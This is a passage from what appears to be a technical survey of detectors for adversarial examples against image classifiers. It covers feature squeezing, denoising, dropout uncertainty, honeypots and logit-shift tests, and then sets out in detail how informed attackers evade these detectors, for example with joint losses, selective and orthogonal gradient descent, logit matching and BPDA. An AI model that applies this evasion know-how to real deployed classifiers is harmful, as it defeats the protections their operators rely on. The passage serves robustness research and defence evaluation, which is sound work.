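| Clean image | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.20 | "truck" |
| Attack that squeezing undoes | 0.04, 0.95, 0.01 | 0.85, 0.12, 0.03 | 1.66 | ⊥ |
| Attack with low confidence | 0.40, 0.55, 0.05 | 0.60, 0.35, 0.05 | 0.40 | "ship" |
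| Attack that survives squeezing | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.25, 0.72, 0.03 | 0.52 | "ship" |

In the third row, squeezing restores the label "truck" but moves only 20% of the probability, so the detector accepts the wrong label. A detector that compared only the labels would have caught this attack.

Xu and colleagues tested up to eleven attacks on each dataset, all by an attacker unaware of the detector. These are the results for the best combination of squeezers:

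| Dataset | Threshold | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0029 | 98.15% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.1402 | 84.53% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories) | 1.2128 | 85.94% | 8.33% |

Feature squeezing detected considerably fewer attacks at stricter thresholds. To compare it with MagNet (see "Restoring the input and reverse-engineering the attack"), Xu and colleagues lowered the false-positive rate to 0.40% on MNIST and 1.28% on CIFAR-10. It then detected 78.75% and 61.88% of the successful attacks, respectively.

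The right squeezer depends on both the images and the attack. On MNIST, one-bit rounding caught only about 56% of the attacks that change a few pixels by a large amount, while 3 × 3 median smoothing caught at least 89%. One-bit rounding damaged clean CIFAR-10 photographs so badly that the threshold had to be 1.9997, almost the maximum score, and the detector caught 1.3% of attacks.

Two of the oldest attacks were the hardest to detect. The combined detector for CIFAR-10 caught 20.8% of fast-gradient-sign examples and 55% of examples from the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats the fast gradient sign step. Xu and colleagues suspect that these attacks make larger changes than the squeezers can undo. But size alone does not explain the result, because the BIM perturbations on CIFAR-10 were smaller on average than those of Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack, and the detector caught at least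 98% of the latter. Each of these rates is based on only about fifty images.

The detector flagged 20% to 25% of the attacks that failed to fool the classifier. Those flags can help an operator notice an attacker who is still searching for an input that works. The defender doesn't need to retrain the classifier, but a detector with three squeezers has to run it four times for every input.

Xu and colleagues also tested an informed attacker on MNIST, using a method by He and colleagues that penalises a high squeeze score during the search. With no limit on the perturbation, 68% of untargeted attacks succeeded. When the changes were clipped to 0.3 per pixel, at most 1% did, although an attack designed for that budget might do better. Choosing the black-and-white cut-off at random reduced the success rate of the unlimited attacks to 17%, but optimising against three cut-offs at once raised it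 to 46.5%. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reported that stronger attacks get past the combined detector (see "How often detectors have been defeated").

### A cleaned copy as a probe

The 3 × 3 mean blur described earlier as a way to restore images is an even simpler disturbance. Li and colleagues, who proposed it, called it "overly simplistic" but found, as Carlini and Wagner report, that it removed fast-gradient-sign attacks. To use the blur for detection, a defender would compare the model's labels before and after blurring and reject the input if they differ.

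Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*, built a detector on this comparison. It makes a denoised copy T(x) of each image x, classifies both, and flags x if the labels C(x) and C(T(x)) differ. Because it compares only labels, it needs no threshold on the probabilities.

The amount of denoising depends on the image's entropy, which measures how varied its pixel values are:

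H = −Σ q_i · log₂ q_i

Here q_i is the share of pixels with brightness i. An image that is half black and half white has an entropy of 1, and one that uses all 256 levels equally has an entropy of 8. For colour images, the detector averages the entropy of the three colour channels. If the entropy is below 4, the detector rounds the pixels to two levels, and if it is between 4 and 5, to four levels. Above 5, it rounds to six levels and also computes a smoothed version of the result. For each pixel, it then keeps the rounded or smoothed value, whichever is closer to the original, which limits the blurring.

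Liang and colleagues report a true-positive rate of 95.00% on 21,673 adversarial examples and a false-positive rate of 2.13% on the same number of clean inputs when the attacker is unaware of the detector. They chose the settings using only fast-gradient-sign examples, but the detector also caught most examples from two stronger methods. Four fifths of the test inputs were MNIST digits, so the overall false-positive rate understates the rate for photographs. The detailed results imply a rate of about 1% for digits and 6.9% for ImageNet photographs.

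The denoised copy had the correct label for 94.16% of the attacks that the detector caught. The system still rejects these inputs, because it uses the copy only for detection. When the labels of the input and the copy differ, denoising may have removed an attack or damaged a clean image. Returning the copy's label would correct many attacks, but it would also mislabel clean images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

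Liang and colleagues tested an attacker aware of the method on 1,000 MNIST images. They changed Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack so that it accepted a result only if the adversarial image and its denoised copy received the same wrong label. The attack succeeded on 67.37% of the images. Their conclusion that the method "raises the bar" is fair, but an attacker who succeeds two times in three is still a serious threat. The failures on the other 32.63% do not prove that those images were safe, because rounding makes gradient descent difficult. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, which gives the search little guidance. The test also did not include photographs.

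### Repeating the prediction with random changes

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, disturb the network and leave the image alone. They use dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Operators normally turn dropout off after training. Here the detector keeps it on, runs the same image through the network T = 50 times, and measures how much the predictions vary:

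U(x) = (1/T) · Σ ŷ_tᵀŷ_t − ȳᵀȳ

The vector ŷ_t holds the class probabilities from pass t, and ȳ is the average of ŷ_t over all passes. U is the sum of the variances of the class probabilities, so it is zero if every pass gives the same probabilities. If half the passes give (0.9, 0.1) and half give (0.1, 0.9), the first term is 0.82, the second is 0.5, and U is 0.32.

On CIFAR-10, uncertainty was higher for the adversarial image than for its original in 92.9% of cases with a Carlini and Wagner attack and in 74.7% with the fast gradient sign method. Random noise of similar size did not have the same effect. With the Carlini and Wagner attack, uncertainty was higher for the adversarial image than for a comparably noisy one in 88% of cases.

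Feinman and colleagues' best-known results come from combining uncertainty with the kernel density score from the previous section. The combined detector had an AUC of 92.59% on MNIST, 90.20% on SVHN and 85.54% on CIFAR-10. The harmless inputs in these tests included noisy images as well as clean ones, so the detector could not do well just by flagging noise.

Carlini and Wagner tested uncertainty alone, with 30 passes per image. When their attack did not account for the detector, the detector caught 75% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Unlike most detectors they studied, it did better on the harder dataset. They later defeated it with an attack designed to evade it, which needed a larger perturbation (see "How often detectors have been defeated"). The method also works only on networks with dropout. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes this as a drastic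 limitation, because batch normalisation, a newer technique, had given better results.

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, add random noise to the image and examine the logits, the raw class scores that the network converts into probabilities. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds between the two classes. For the predicted class y and every other class z, the detector measures how far noise η shifts that difference on average:

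shift_z(x) = E[ (Z_z − Z_y)(x + η) − (Z_z − Z_y)(x) ]

Z_z and Z_y are the logits of the two classes. Clean images shift too, so the detector subtracts the average shift for clean images with the same pair of classes and divides by the standard deviation. It flags the input if the result for any class z is too high.

A large change in the logits can produce only a small change in the probabilities. Suppose a classifier labels an attacked image of a truck "ship", and the "ship" logit exceeds the "truck" logit by 10. Adding noise reduces the gap to 6. If these are the only two plausible classes, the probability of "ship" falls from 99.995% to 99.75%, and the feature-squeezing score is only 0.005. But if noise shifts the logit gap for clean ship images towards "truck" by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, a shift of 4 is seven standard deviations above the mean. The test can therefore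 detect an attack even if noise never changes the label. The class with the largest abnormal shift, here "truck", is also a reasonable guess at the original label.

### Comparing two classifiers

The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector of Tian and colleagues (2021) replaces the random changes with one fixed alternative view of the image. As Bryniarski and colleagues describe it, the defender builds a second classifier with the same structure as the first but places a wavelet transform in front of it. A wavelet transform separates an image into coarse shapes and finer details at several scales. The detector's input is the list of differences between the two classifiers' outputs:

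S(x) = { f_i(x) − g_i(x) } for i = 1, …, K

Here f_i and g_i are the outputs of the original and the second classifier for class i, and K is the number of classes.

Tian and colleagues conjecture that adversarial examples tend to lie near sharply curved parts of the decision boundary, while clean images lie farther away. The second classifier has a slightly different boundary, so the two should disagree more often about adversarial examples. The detector's reported AUC was 95% against the attack it handled worst. According to Bryniarski and colleagues, attacks in the original evaluation succeeded at most 9% of the time, for a budget of 0.01 and a false-positive rate of 5%. Bryniarski and colleagues then defeated the detector themselves (see "How often detectors have been defeated").

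### Honeypots

Honeypots also change the classifier. Shan and colleagues (2020) deliberately give the network a weakness that attackers are likely to find, rather than relying on adversarial examples being fragile. During training, the defender adds a chosen pattern, called a trapdoor, to some images and teaches the network to associate it with a particular label. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the trapdoors for each label are five sets of randomly selected 3 × 3 squares.

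The trapdoor creates a shortcut to the label. An attacker who uses gradient descent to reach that label should find the shortcut before any natural weakness, and the resulting perturbation should affect the network much as the trapdoor does. The defender can recognise this effect in advance by averaging the network's activations over many images that contain the trapdoor. That average is the trapdoor's signature:

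flag x if cos( e(x), S_Δ ) > φ

The vector e(x) contains the input's activations, S_Δ is the signature of trapdoor Δ, cos is their cosine similarity, and φ is the threshold. The detector leaves out randomly chosen units from both vectors, which makes the comparison harder for an attacker to predict.

In the original evaluation, 2% of attacks succeeded at a budget of 0.01. Bryniarski and colleagues confirmed that the trap works on a simple attack, the fast gradient sign method. On CIFAR-10, this attack reduced the classifier's accuracy from 87% to 6%, but the detector separated the attacked images from clean ones with an AUC of 99.4%. The design fails if the attacker can produce the wrong label in another way, and Bryniarski and colleagues found ways to do so (see "How often detectors have been defeated").

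### When attacks are stable and clean inputs are not

Detectors that disturb the input or the network assume that clean predictions are more stable than adversarial ones. The feature-squeezing thresholds show how much the stability of clean predictions depends on the dataset. On MNIST, a threshold of 0.0029 accepted 95% of clean digits because squeezing hardly changed their predictions. On CIFAR-10, the threshold had to be almost 400 times as high, because squeezing moved more than 57% of the probability between classes for about one clean photograph in twenty.

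Clean images near a decision boundary often show more than one object or are hard to recognise. Liang and colleagues give the example of a picture of mixed fruit that a classifier labelled "pineapple" at 19.55% confidence, with lemon and jackfruit as other possible labels. Denoising changed the label to "lemon", so the detector wrongly flagged the clean image as adversarial. The researchers also attacked a pineapple image, which the classifier then labelled "sea anemone" at 19.76% confidence. Denoising did not change that label, even though the confidence was similarly low.

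An attacker can also make the wrong label more stable by continuing past the decision boundary. In Carlini and Wagner's attack, the setting κ is the minimum margin by which the wrong label's logit must exceed every other. A moderate margin made little difference to the denoising detector, whose true-positive rate on MNIST fell from 98.89% at κ = 0 to 96.38% at κ = 4. The drop was larger for fast-gradient-sign attacks on ImageNet, where doubling the budget from 1/255 to 2/255 lowered the rate from 89.56% to 78.90%. Carlini and Wagner had to make the perturbation about three times as large for the wrong label to persist after mean blur.

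Dropout uncertainty was much worse at detecting attacks that went far past the decision boundary. Feinman and colleagues ran two versions of BIM on CIFAR-10. When the attack stopped as soon as the label changed, uncertainty was higher than for the original image in 83.4% of cases. When it continued well past that point for a fixed number of steps, uncertainty was higher in only 4.0%. The network's predictions were then usually at least as consistent for the adversarial image as for the clean one, so a threshold on uncertainty would favour the attacker. The combined detector still worked because the density score fell in 98.8% of cases under this longer attack.

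A stronger disturbance can catch attacks that go farther past the boundary, but it will also change the labels of more clean images. When Liang and colleagues rounded ImageNet photographs to ten brightness levels, the detector caught 66.84% of fast-gradient-sign attacks, and 95.27% of its flags were correct. With only two levels, it caught 94.35%, but just 57.51% of its flags were correct, even though the test contained far more attacks than most real services receive.

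## How an attacker who knows the detector evades it

To fool a bare image classifier, an attacker needs a perturbed image x̂ that receives the wrong label. If the classifier f has a detector g, the same image has to meet two conditions within the perturbation budget:

f(x̂) = t and g(x̂) ≤ τ, with ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε

As before, t is the target label and τ is the detector's threshold. PGD keeps the image within the budget by clipping, so gradient descent only has to get the image classified as t. But a detector adds a second condition that depends on the pixels in complicated ways, as Bryniarski and colleagues point out, and gradient descent can minimise only one number at a time.

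### Adding the two losses together

The obvious solution is to combine the two conditions in one number:

minimise L(f, x̂, t) + λ · g(x̂)

The weight λ sets how much evading the detector matters compared with fooling the classifier. If λ is too small, the search finds images that the classifier mislabels but the detector flags. If λ is too large, it finds images that pass the detector but that the classifier still labels correctly. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, searched for the weight by hand and found that 5 was too small, 10 was too large and 8 worked. The attacker doesn't know the right range in advance, and the right weight may change during the search.

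Sometimes no weight works. The table gives invented numbers for three images within the budget. The classifier term is negative if the classifier mislabels the image, and the detector term is negative if the detector accepts it.

| Image | Classifier term | Detector term | Sum, λ = 0.5 | Sum, λ = 1 | Sum, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong label, accepted | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.75 | −1 | −1.5 |
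| B: correct label, accepted | 1 | −4 | −1 | −3 | −7 |
| C: wrong label, flagged | −4 | 1 | −3.5 | −3 | −2 |

Only image A is a successful attack, but for every value of λ, either B or C has a lower sum. Bryniarski and colleagues call this problem perturbation waste, because the attack uses its allowed perturbation to push one term far past the point where its condition holds, while the other condition still fails.

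One remedy is to count a term as zero once its condition holds. The sums are then 0 for A, 1 for B and λ for C, so A has the lowest sum. Carlini and Wagner used such a cap against the kernel density detector, which flags inputs in sparse regions. Their penalty applied only while the image's density was below the median for the training images. They also split the search into two phases. The first produced an image that fooled the classifier, and the second changed that image to pass the detector, so each phase could use its own weight.

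Joint losses, which cover both the classifier and the detector in a single objective, are still common. All four adaptive attacks in *GraphRectify* use one, and the longest takes 100 steps.

### Turning the detector into an extra class

Carlini and Wagner also found a way to avoid the separate weight λ. They combine a classifier with N classes and its detector into a single classifier G with N + 1 classes:

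G(x)_i = Z_F(x)_i for i = 1, …, N

G(x)_{N+1} = (Z_D(x) + 1) · max_j Z_F(x)_j

Z_F contains the classifier's logits, and Z_D is the detector's logit, which is positive when the detector flags the input. As long as the largest class logit is positive, the extra class has the highest logit exactly when Z_D is positive. Suppose the logits are 8 for "truck" and 5 for "ship". If Z_D is 0.5, the extra class's logit is 1.5 × 8 = 12 and G returns "adversarial". If Z_D is −0.25, the extra class's logit is 0.75 × 8 = 6 and G returns "truck".

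The attacker can now run an existing attack on G as if it were an ordinary classifier. If G returns "ship" for the perturbed truck, the image has the wrong label and the detector accepts it. Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises

‖x̂ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x̂), where ℓ(x̂) = max( max over i ≠ t of G(x̂)_i − G(x̂)_t, −κ )

The loss ℓ compares the target class's score with the highest score among the other classes, which may be that of the true label or the extra class. The attack therefore works against whichever of the other classes currently scores highest. Once the target leads by the margin κ, increasing the lead no longer reduces the loss.

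The constant c balances the loss against the size of the perturbation, and the attack finds it by binary search. The best c is roughly the inverse of the size of the loss's gradient, so no single c works throughout if that size changes by several orders of magnitude during the search. Carlini and Wagner therefore built G to be "mostly linear" and used logits rather than probabilities. With two classes, a small change in the logit gap changes the probability about 5,500 times less when the gap is 10 than when it is 0.

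The same construction failed against dropout uncertainty, a detector that runs the network repeatedly with random units switched off, which still caught 60% of the attacks. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to the uncertainty score, which is computed from probabilities, and then succeeded with a different loss. The first attempt alone would have made the detector look much stronger than it was.

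*Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that images made by attacking G fooled even the undefended classifier less often than images made by attacking the classifier alone. The paper suggests that the joint model probably gives a weaker gradient. If so, the attack's weakness partly explains its low success rate against the full defence.

### Selective and orthogonal gradient descent

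Bryniarski and colleagues' selective gradient descent lowers one loss at a time instead of adding the losses together. Before each step, the attacker checks whether the classifier returns the wrong label t. If it does, the step lowers only the detector's score; otherwise, it lowers only the classifier's loss. This avoids wasting perturbation, needs no λ, and works even if one gradient is much larger than the other. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) uses this kind of attack to train detectors (see "Detectors trained or proved to withstand an informed attacker").

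The two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, so each step undoes much of the previous one. Orthogonal gradient descent removes the part of the step that would affect the other condition. Let a be the gradient of the classifier's loss and b the gradient of the detector's score. To lower the classifier's loss, the attacker moves against the direction

d = a − ( a·b / b·b ) · b

The subtraction leaves only the part of a that is at right angles to b. (The formula printed in the paper, read by the usual convention, subtracts the wrong projection. The rule here follows the paper's description in words.)

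Take an image with two pixels, a = (1, 0) and b = (−0.8, 0.6). Then a·b = −0.8 and b·b = 1, so

d = (1, 0) + 0.8 · (−0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, 0.48)

The product d·b is −0.288 + 0.288 = 0, so a small step along d leaves the detector's score unchanged to first order. When the attacker lowers the detector's score instead, swapping a and b in the same calculation gives the direction (0, 0.6).

The next table shows how one step of each kind changes the two quantities, in multiples of the step size α.

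| Step | Classifier loss | Detector score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier step | −1 | +0.8 |
| Plain detector step | +0.8 | −1 |
| **Both plain steps** | **−0.2** | **−0.2** |
| Orthogonal classifier step | −0.36 | 0 |
| Orthogonal detector step | 0 | −0.36 |
| **Both orthogonal steps** | **−0.36** | **−0.36** |

Both pairs of steps move the image in the same overall direction, but the orthogonal pair moves it 1.8 times as far. This fits Carlini's view of an earlier version of the method, which made only the classifier steps orthogonal. He considered the plain and orthogonal versions equivalent given enough steps, but thought the orthogonal one was more efficient when steps are limited.

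Real attacks satisfy the right-angle condition only approximately. Under an L∞ budget, PGD normally uses only the sign of each gradient value, which turns (0.36, 0.48) into (1, 1). A step against (1, 1) raises the detector's score slightly. If the two gradients are exactly opposite, nothing is left after the subtraction and the attack stalls. Neither the selective nor the orthogonal version did better against every detector (see "How often detectors have been defeated"), and Bryniarski and colleagues advise against applying their method without considering how the particular detector works.

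### Choosing the right objective

An attack can also fail because its loss is a poor measure of success. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen published defences and found several such cases. One defence trains a separate detector for each class, but uses only the detector for the predicted class and rejects the input if that detector's score is too low. The designers' own attack tried to fool the detectors for all the wrong classes at once, which wasted budget on detectors that the defence would not use. Tramèr and colleagues instead ran a separate attack for each wrong class, raising only that class's classifier output and detector score, and kept the best result.

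A variant of this defence drops the classifier and returns the class whose detector gives the highest score. The designers attacked it by trying to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. But raising every score equally also achieves this and leaves the label unchanged, so an attack could optimise this objective perfectly and still fail.

A simpler objective can fool the classifier and the detector together. The attacker picks a clean image x_t from another class and makes the perturbed image resemble it inside the network:

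minimise ‖ z(x̂) − z(x_t) ‖²

In feature matching, the attacker perturbs an image to produce x̂, whose vector z is meant to match that of a clean image x_t. The vector z holds the logits or the activations of an earlier layer, and the method is called logit matching when it holds the logits. If the match is close, the classifier gives x̂ the label of x_t, and any detector score computed from z is close to the score of a clean image.

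Tramèr and colleagues evaded the detector of Roth and colleagues by combining logit matching with averaging over noise. The detector measures how far random noise shifts the gaps between logits. Ordinary attacks that stop just past the decision boundary stand out because they are unusually sensitive to noise. PGD goes further but stands out because it makes the classifier unusually confident, so noise can shrink the gap more. Averaging the attack over many noise patterns makes it less sensitive to noise but does not prevent the excessive confidence. Logit matching gives the attack a normal level of confidence by copying a clean image's logits.

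Some detectors also flag unusually low scores. The detector in *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) computes two measures of inconsistency between a network's layers and outputs, ranks each against clean inputs, maps the ranks onto a normal distribution and adds the squares of the resulting values, so an input far below average on either measure gets a high total. An attacker therefore has to aim for typical values, because driving both measures far down would be caught.

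### Random detectors and detectors without a usable gradient

If a detector uses random noise or dropout, its gradient changes from run to run. The attacker can average the gradient over n random draws r_1, …, r_n:

∇E[ g_r(x) ] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇g_{r_i}(x)

This technique is called expectation over transformation. Carlini and Wagner's successful attack on dropout uncertainty is similar. They fixed several copies of the network, each with different units switched off, and minimised the average loss over all of them. If nearly every copy labels the image "ship", the detector's random copies will probably agree, so the measured uncertainty will be low. They computed the loss from logits, which also avoided the problem that made their first attempt fail.

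Some detectors contain steps that block the gradient, such as rounding. An attacker can get around this with the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real step to compute the output but uses the derivative of a smooth substitute to compute the gradient. For rounding and many denoising steps, the substitute can return its input unchanged. If the resulting gradient indicates that brightening a pixel would help, the attacker keeps brightening it until the rounded value changes.

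Tramèr and colleagues recommend BPDA only as a last resort, because a simpler change is often enough. One defence they studied applied an exponential and then a logarithm to its outputs. These operations cancel mathematically, but they made the gradient numerically unstable, and an attacker could break the defence by removing them. The ranks in Yun and colleagues' detector also block the gradient, since a small change in a measure usually leaves its rank the same. An attacker can skip the ranking and push the two underlying measures towards their medians on clean inputs.

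The SPAM detector needed a more elaborate substitute because its counts of pixel differences change in jumps and so have no usable gradient. Bryniarski and colleagues wrote a version of the counting step that has one, trained a small neural network on the resulting features, and used that network's gradients for the attack. They also replaced the original design's final classifier with a neural network, so their result is strong evidence against the SPAM features but a less direct test of the published detector.

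An attacker without access to the detector can attack a substitute detector and use the resulting images against the real one. Carlini and Wagner tested this on the detector of Metzen and colleagues, with an attacker who knew the classifier and lacked only the detector. They split the training data in half and trained one detector on each half. On MNIST, 84% of the images that evaded one detector also evaded the other. Aiming for higher confidence, with a perturbation 28% larger, raised this to 98%.

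Transfer is less reliable when the two models are less alike. Tramèr and colleagues note that networks with the same architecture can develop very different internal representations when trained from different random weights. By their estimate, even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so a failed transfer attack is weak evidence that a detector works.

An attacker can sometimes reconstruct information that the designer keeps secret. Ordinary attacks on a honeypot, for example, produce activations that resemble the trapdoor's secret signature. Carlini averaged these activations to estimate the signature, then used the estimate to evade the baseline version of the detector. An attacker who can only send inputs and observe the responses needs a different method (see "Detection when the attacker can only send queries").

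### When a failed attack is evidence for the detector

A successful attack proves that the system has a weakness, but a failed one may mean either that no adversarial example exists within the budget or that the attack was too weak to find one. Gradient masking is a common reason that attacks miss examples that do exist, because the gradient does not lead to them.

In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), Metzen and colleagues found that a "dynamic" detector, trained against attacks that also target the detector, was considerably harder to fool. They suggest that it may have fewer weak spots, but also that the remaining ones may be so irregular that gradient descent has trouble finding them. If so, an attacker could still succeed with a different search method.

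Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated gradient masking in a classifier that keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations survive, so the loss consists of flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, and the gradient describes only the current stretch. Their attack found the broader slope by averaging over 20,000 random perturbations at each step, and it reduced the classifier's accuracy from 50% to 0.16%.

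Other defenses looked robust only because they were tested with weak attacks. The original evaluation of one group of classifiers used an attack with ten steps, each a tenth of the perturbation budget. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 250 lowered it to 10%, and also making three attempts per image lowered it to 7%. A different attack reduced it to zero.

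Some implausible results show that an attack is weak. An attack that fails even with an unlimited perturbation is faulty, because the attacker could replace the whole input. High accuracy under a very large budget is another sign. One defence had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at an L∞ budget of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. That budget lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Vashagh and Razavi-Far recommend reporting the attack's success rate alongside the detection results, so that readers can see whether a detector was tested only against weak attacks.

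Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, go beyond such warning signs and test the attack itself. Their binarization test plants an adversarial example and checks whether the attack can find it:

1. The tester takes a clean image and samples many random points well inside the budget and at least one on its edge.
2. The tester keeps the original network except for its last layer, and trains a new last layer to separate the inner points from the edge points. If the separation is perfect, each edge point is an adversarial example for the clean image.
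3. The tester runs the original attack on the new classifier and repeats the procedure for many images. An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of them.
4. The tester also tries random perturbations. If these succeed about as often as the attack, the test was too easy or the attack is poor.

If a system has a detector, the tester redraws the edge points until the detector accepts them. The attack then has to find an image that both changes the label and passes the detector. But the detector was designed for a different task and may rarely flag anything in this test, so an attack that ignores the detector could still pass.

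Zimmermann and colleagues add an inverted test. The tester chooses edge points that the detector flags and reverses the detector's decision, so the attack has to change the label and trigger the detector. An attack has to pass both the original test and the inverted one. If it passes only one, it probably targets only the classifier.

The original attacks on eleven of thirteen published defences failed these tests, including those on all three detectors in the study. Yang and colleagues, who designed one of the detectors, had used an attack that did not account for it. This attack succeeded in 26% of the regular tests and 63% of the inverted ones. Zimmermann and colleagues replaced it with a feature-matching attack that scored 99% and also broke the real defence.

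A high score doesn't guarantee a sound evaluation. One attack passed the tests, but the original study had wrongly used it to move each image away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the true label. As a result, the attack sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The tests could not catch this misuse because their new classifier labels every clean image correctly.

A low score on the test with planted examples doesn't mean that the defence works, either. Bryniarski and colleagues' attack on the honeypot detector broke the defence but scored below 95%, which suggests that a stronger attack exists. Testers also can't rely on a fixed set of proven attacks, because for any given attack, it is possible to build a weak defence that stops it. Tramèr and colleagues call this an informal "no-free-lunch" theorem. Attacks that defeated earlier detectors are therefore useful as a first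 check, but a failed attack is much stronger evidence that a detector works if the tester designed the attack for that detector and showed that it can find planted examples.

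## How often detectors have been defeated

People who design a detector usually test it themselves and report good results. Three studies, from 2017, 2020 and 2021, retested published defences with attacks written for each one. The studies covered sixteen detectors that accept or reject individual inputs, and an informed attacker got past all sixteen. Some failed before the attacker even tried to evade them, but one forced the attacker to make the perturbation about five times as large, and one still worked on a minority of images.

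### The first ten proposals

Carlini and Wagner studied ten schemes for detecting adversarial examples, taken from the first seven papers to propose any. Their sample therefore included nearly all the schemes that existed at the time. Code for seven of the schemes was unavailable, even on request, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild those from the published descriptions.

Only seven of the ten are detectors in the sense used here. Of the other three, the maximum mean discrepancy test evaluates a whole set of images. Mean blur and a scheme by Bhagoji and colleagues change the input and then classify the result. Bhagoji's scheme keeps only an image's leading principal components.

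On CIFAR-10, six of the seven detectors did badly even against an attacker who did not know about them. Metzen's detector caught 99% of attacks made with the fast gradient sign method or JSMA. The best version of it that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of attacks made with their stronger method and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images.

Li and colleagues, who analyse the principal components of a network's activations, had reported that the first stage of their detector caught 80% of attacks with no false positives. They had used an older attack. Against the stronger one, the first stage caught 62% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 37% on MNIST, and 56% at 40% on CIFAR-10. The detector rejects an input if any of its stages does, so the false alarms pile up, and the complete detector rejected 92% of clean digits and 98% of clean CIFAR-10 images. (Li and colleagues had worked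 on ImageNet, which Carlini and Wagner did not test.)

Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector, which uses the late principal components of the pixels, separated clean digits from attacked ones on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the black border around each digit. The edge pixels are nearly always black, and the last 74 of the 784 components capture almost nothing but those pixels, which attacks brighten slightly. An attacker can avoid this by leaving the late components unchanged, and on CIFAR-10, which has no such border, the components of clean and attacked images did not differ detectably.

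The batch test also failed to distinguish attacked images from clean ones, whether it was given 100 digits or even 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The attack minimizes the perturbation, which probably makes the difference too small for such a test to detect.

Carlini and Wagner measured how much an informed attacker had to change an image, in average L2 distance, for the classifier to give it a chosen wrong label without the detector flagging it. The last two columns of the table give that distance as a multiple of the distance needed without a detector.

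| Detector | Unaware attacker, CIFAR-10 | Informed attacker, MNIST | Informed attacker, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse: extra "adversarial" class | 70% caught, 40% false positives | 1.10 | under 1.05 |
| Gong: separate network | 70% caught, 40% false positives | 1.13 | under 1.05 |
| Metzen: network on activations | 81% caught, 28% false positives | – | 1.34 |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel: components of pixels | no detectable difference | evaded, no distance given | ordinary attack suffices |
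| Li: components of activations | 98% of clean images rejected | unusable already | unusable already |
| Feinman: kernel density | attacks usually look more typical | 1.86 | ordinary attack suffices |
| Feinman: dropout uncertainty | 95% caught | 1.80 | about 5 |

The attacks on Grosse's and Gong's detectors succeeded on every MNIST image. The attack on Metzen's detector increased the distance between the original and adversarial images by 34%, but this was a small increase in absolute terms, from 0.169 to 0.227. The changes to the images remained invisible.

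Carlini and Wagner say dropout uncertainty is the only one of the ten defences that they did not completely break, although their attack fooled it 98% of the time. An attacker who knows the exact network can normally exploit a weakness peculiar to it with a very small change. Dropout removes most of this advantage because the image has to fool nearly all versions of the network. The image must therefore be robust, like one made on one network to fool another that the attacker has never seen. On CIFAR-10, images that transfer between networks need about four times the perturbation of images that do not.

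Dropout detection does not stop the attack. The average L2 distance on CIFAR-10 was 1.1, and Carlini and Wagner still judged the changes imperceptible. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that distance corresponds to a change of about 5/255 in each value when the attacker spreads it evenly. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows a distance of up to 1.74, so a fivefold increase can still leave an attacker within the budget that researchers now commonly use. On MNIST, evading the density detector took slightly larger changes than evading dropout (a distance of 3.81 against 3.68, compared with 2.05 without a detector), and people begin to notice changes of that size.

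Hiding a detector's parameters also gave little protection. An attacker who trained a copy of Grosse's detector on different data fooled the real one 98% of the time, at an average distance of 5.3 from the original images, compared with 5.1 when there was no detector. An attacker with 5% of the MNIST training images defeated the density detector with perturbations no larger than a fully informed attacker needed. Images made to fool one network with dropout fooled a second one 90% of the time, and 98% of the time when the attacker made the perturbation 15% larger.

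### Five detectors among thirteen defences

In 2017 hardly any designers tested adaptive attacks on their own defences. By 2020 nearly all did, and Tramèr and colleagues asked whether the defences had become stronger as a result. They chose thirteen defences, each based on a different idea, from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, and published all the results. All thirteen did substantially worse than their designers had claimed. Twelve of the thirteen design teams replied and confirmed the findings.

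Eight of the thirteen try to label every input. The other five can reject:

| Detector | Designers' result | Result of the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Roth and colleagues: shifts in logits under noise | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected |
| Li, Bradshaw and Sharma: generative classifier | accuracy above zero even at a budget of 25/255 | accuracy of 1% or less at 8/255 |
| Yang and colleagues: speech recognition | attack often failed, even with no limit on its size | 100% success, perturbation 12% larger |
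| Yin, Kolouri and Rohde: one detector per class | accuracy 30% | accuracy 11% |
| Hu and colleagues: noise and distance to the boundary | – | accuracy under 1%, no attacks detected |

The image results are for CIFAR-10, and the new attack's budget is 8/255 in the first, second and fourth rows. Hu's detector also failed on ImageNet.

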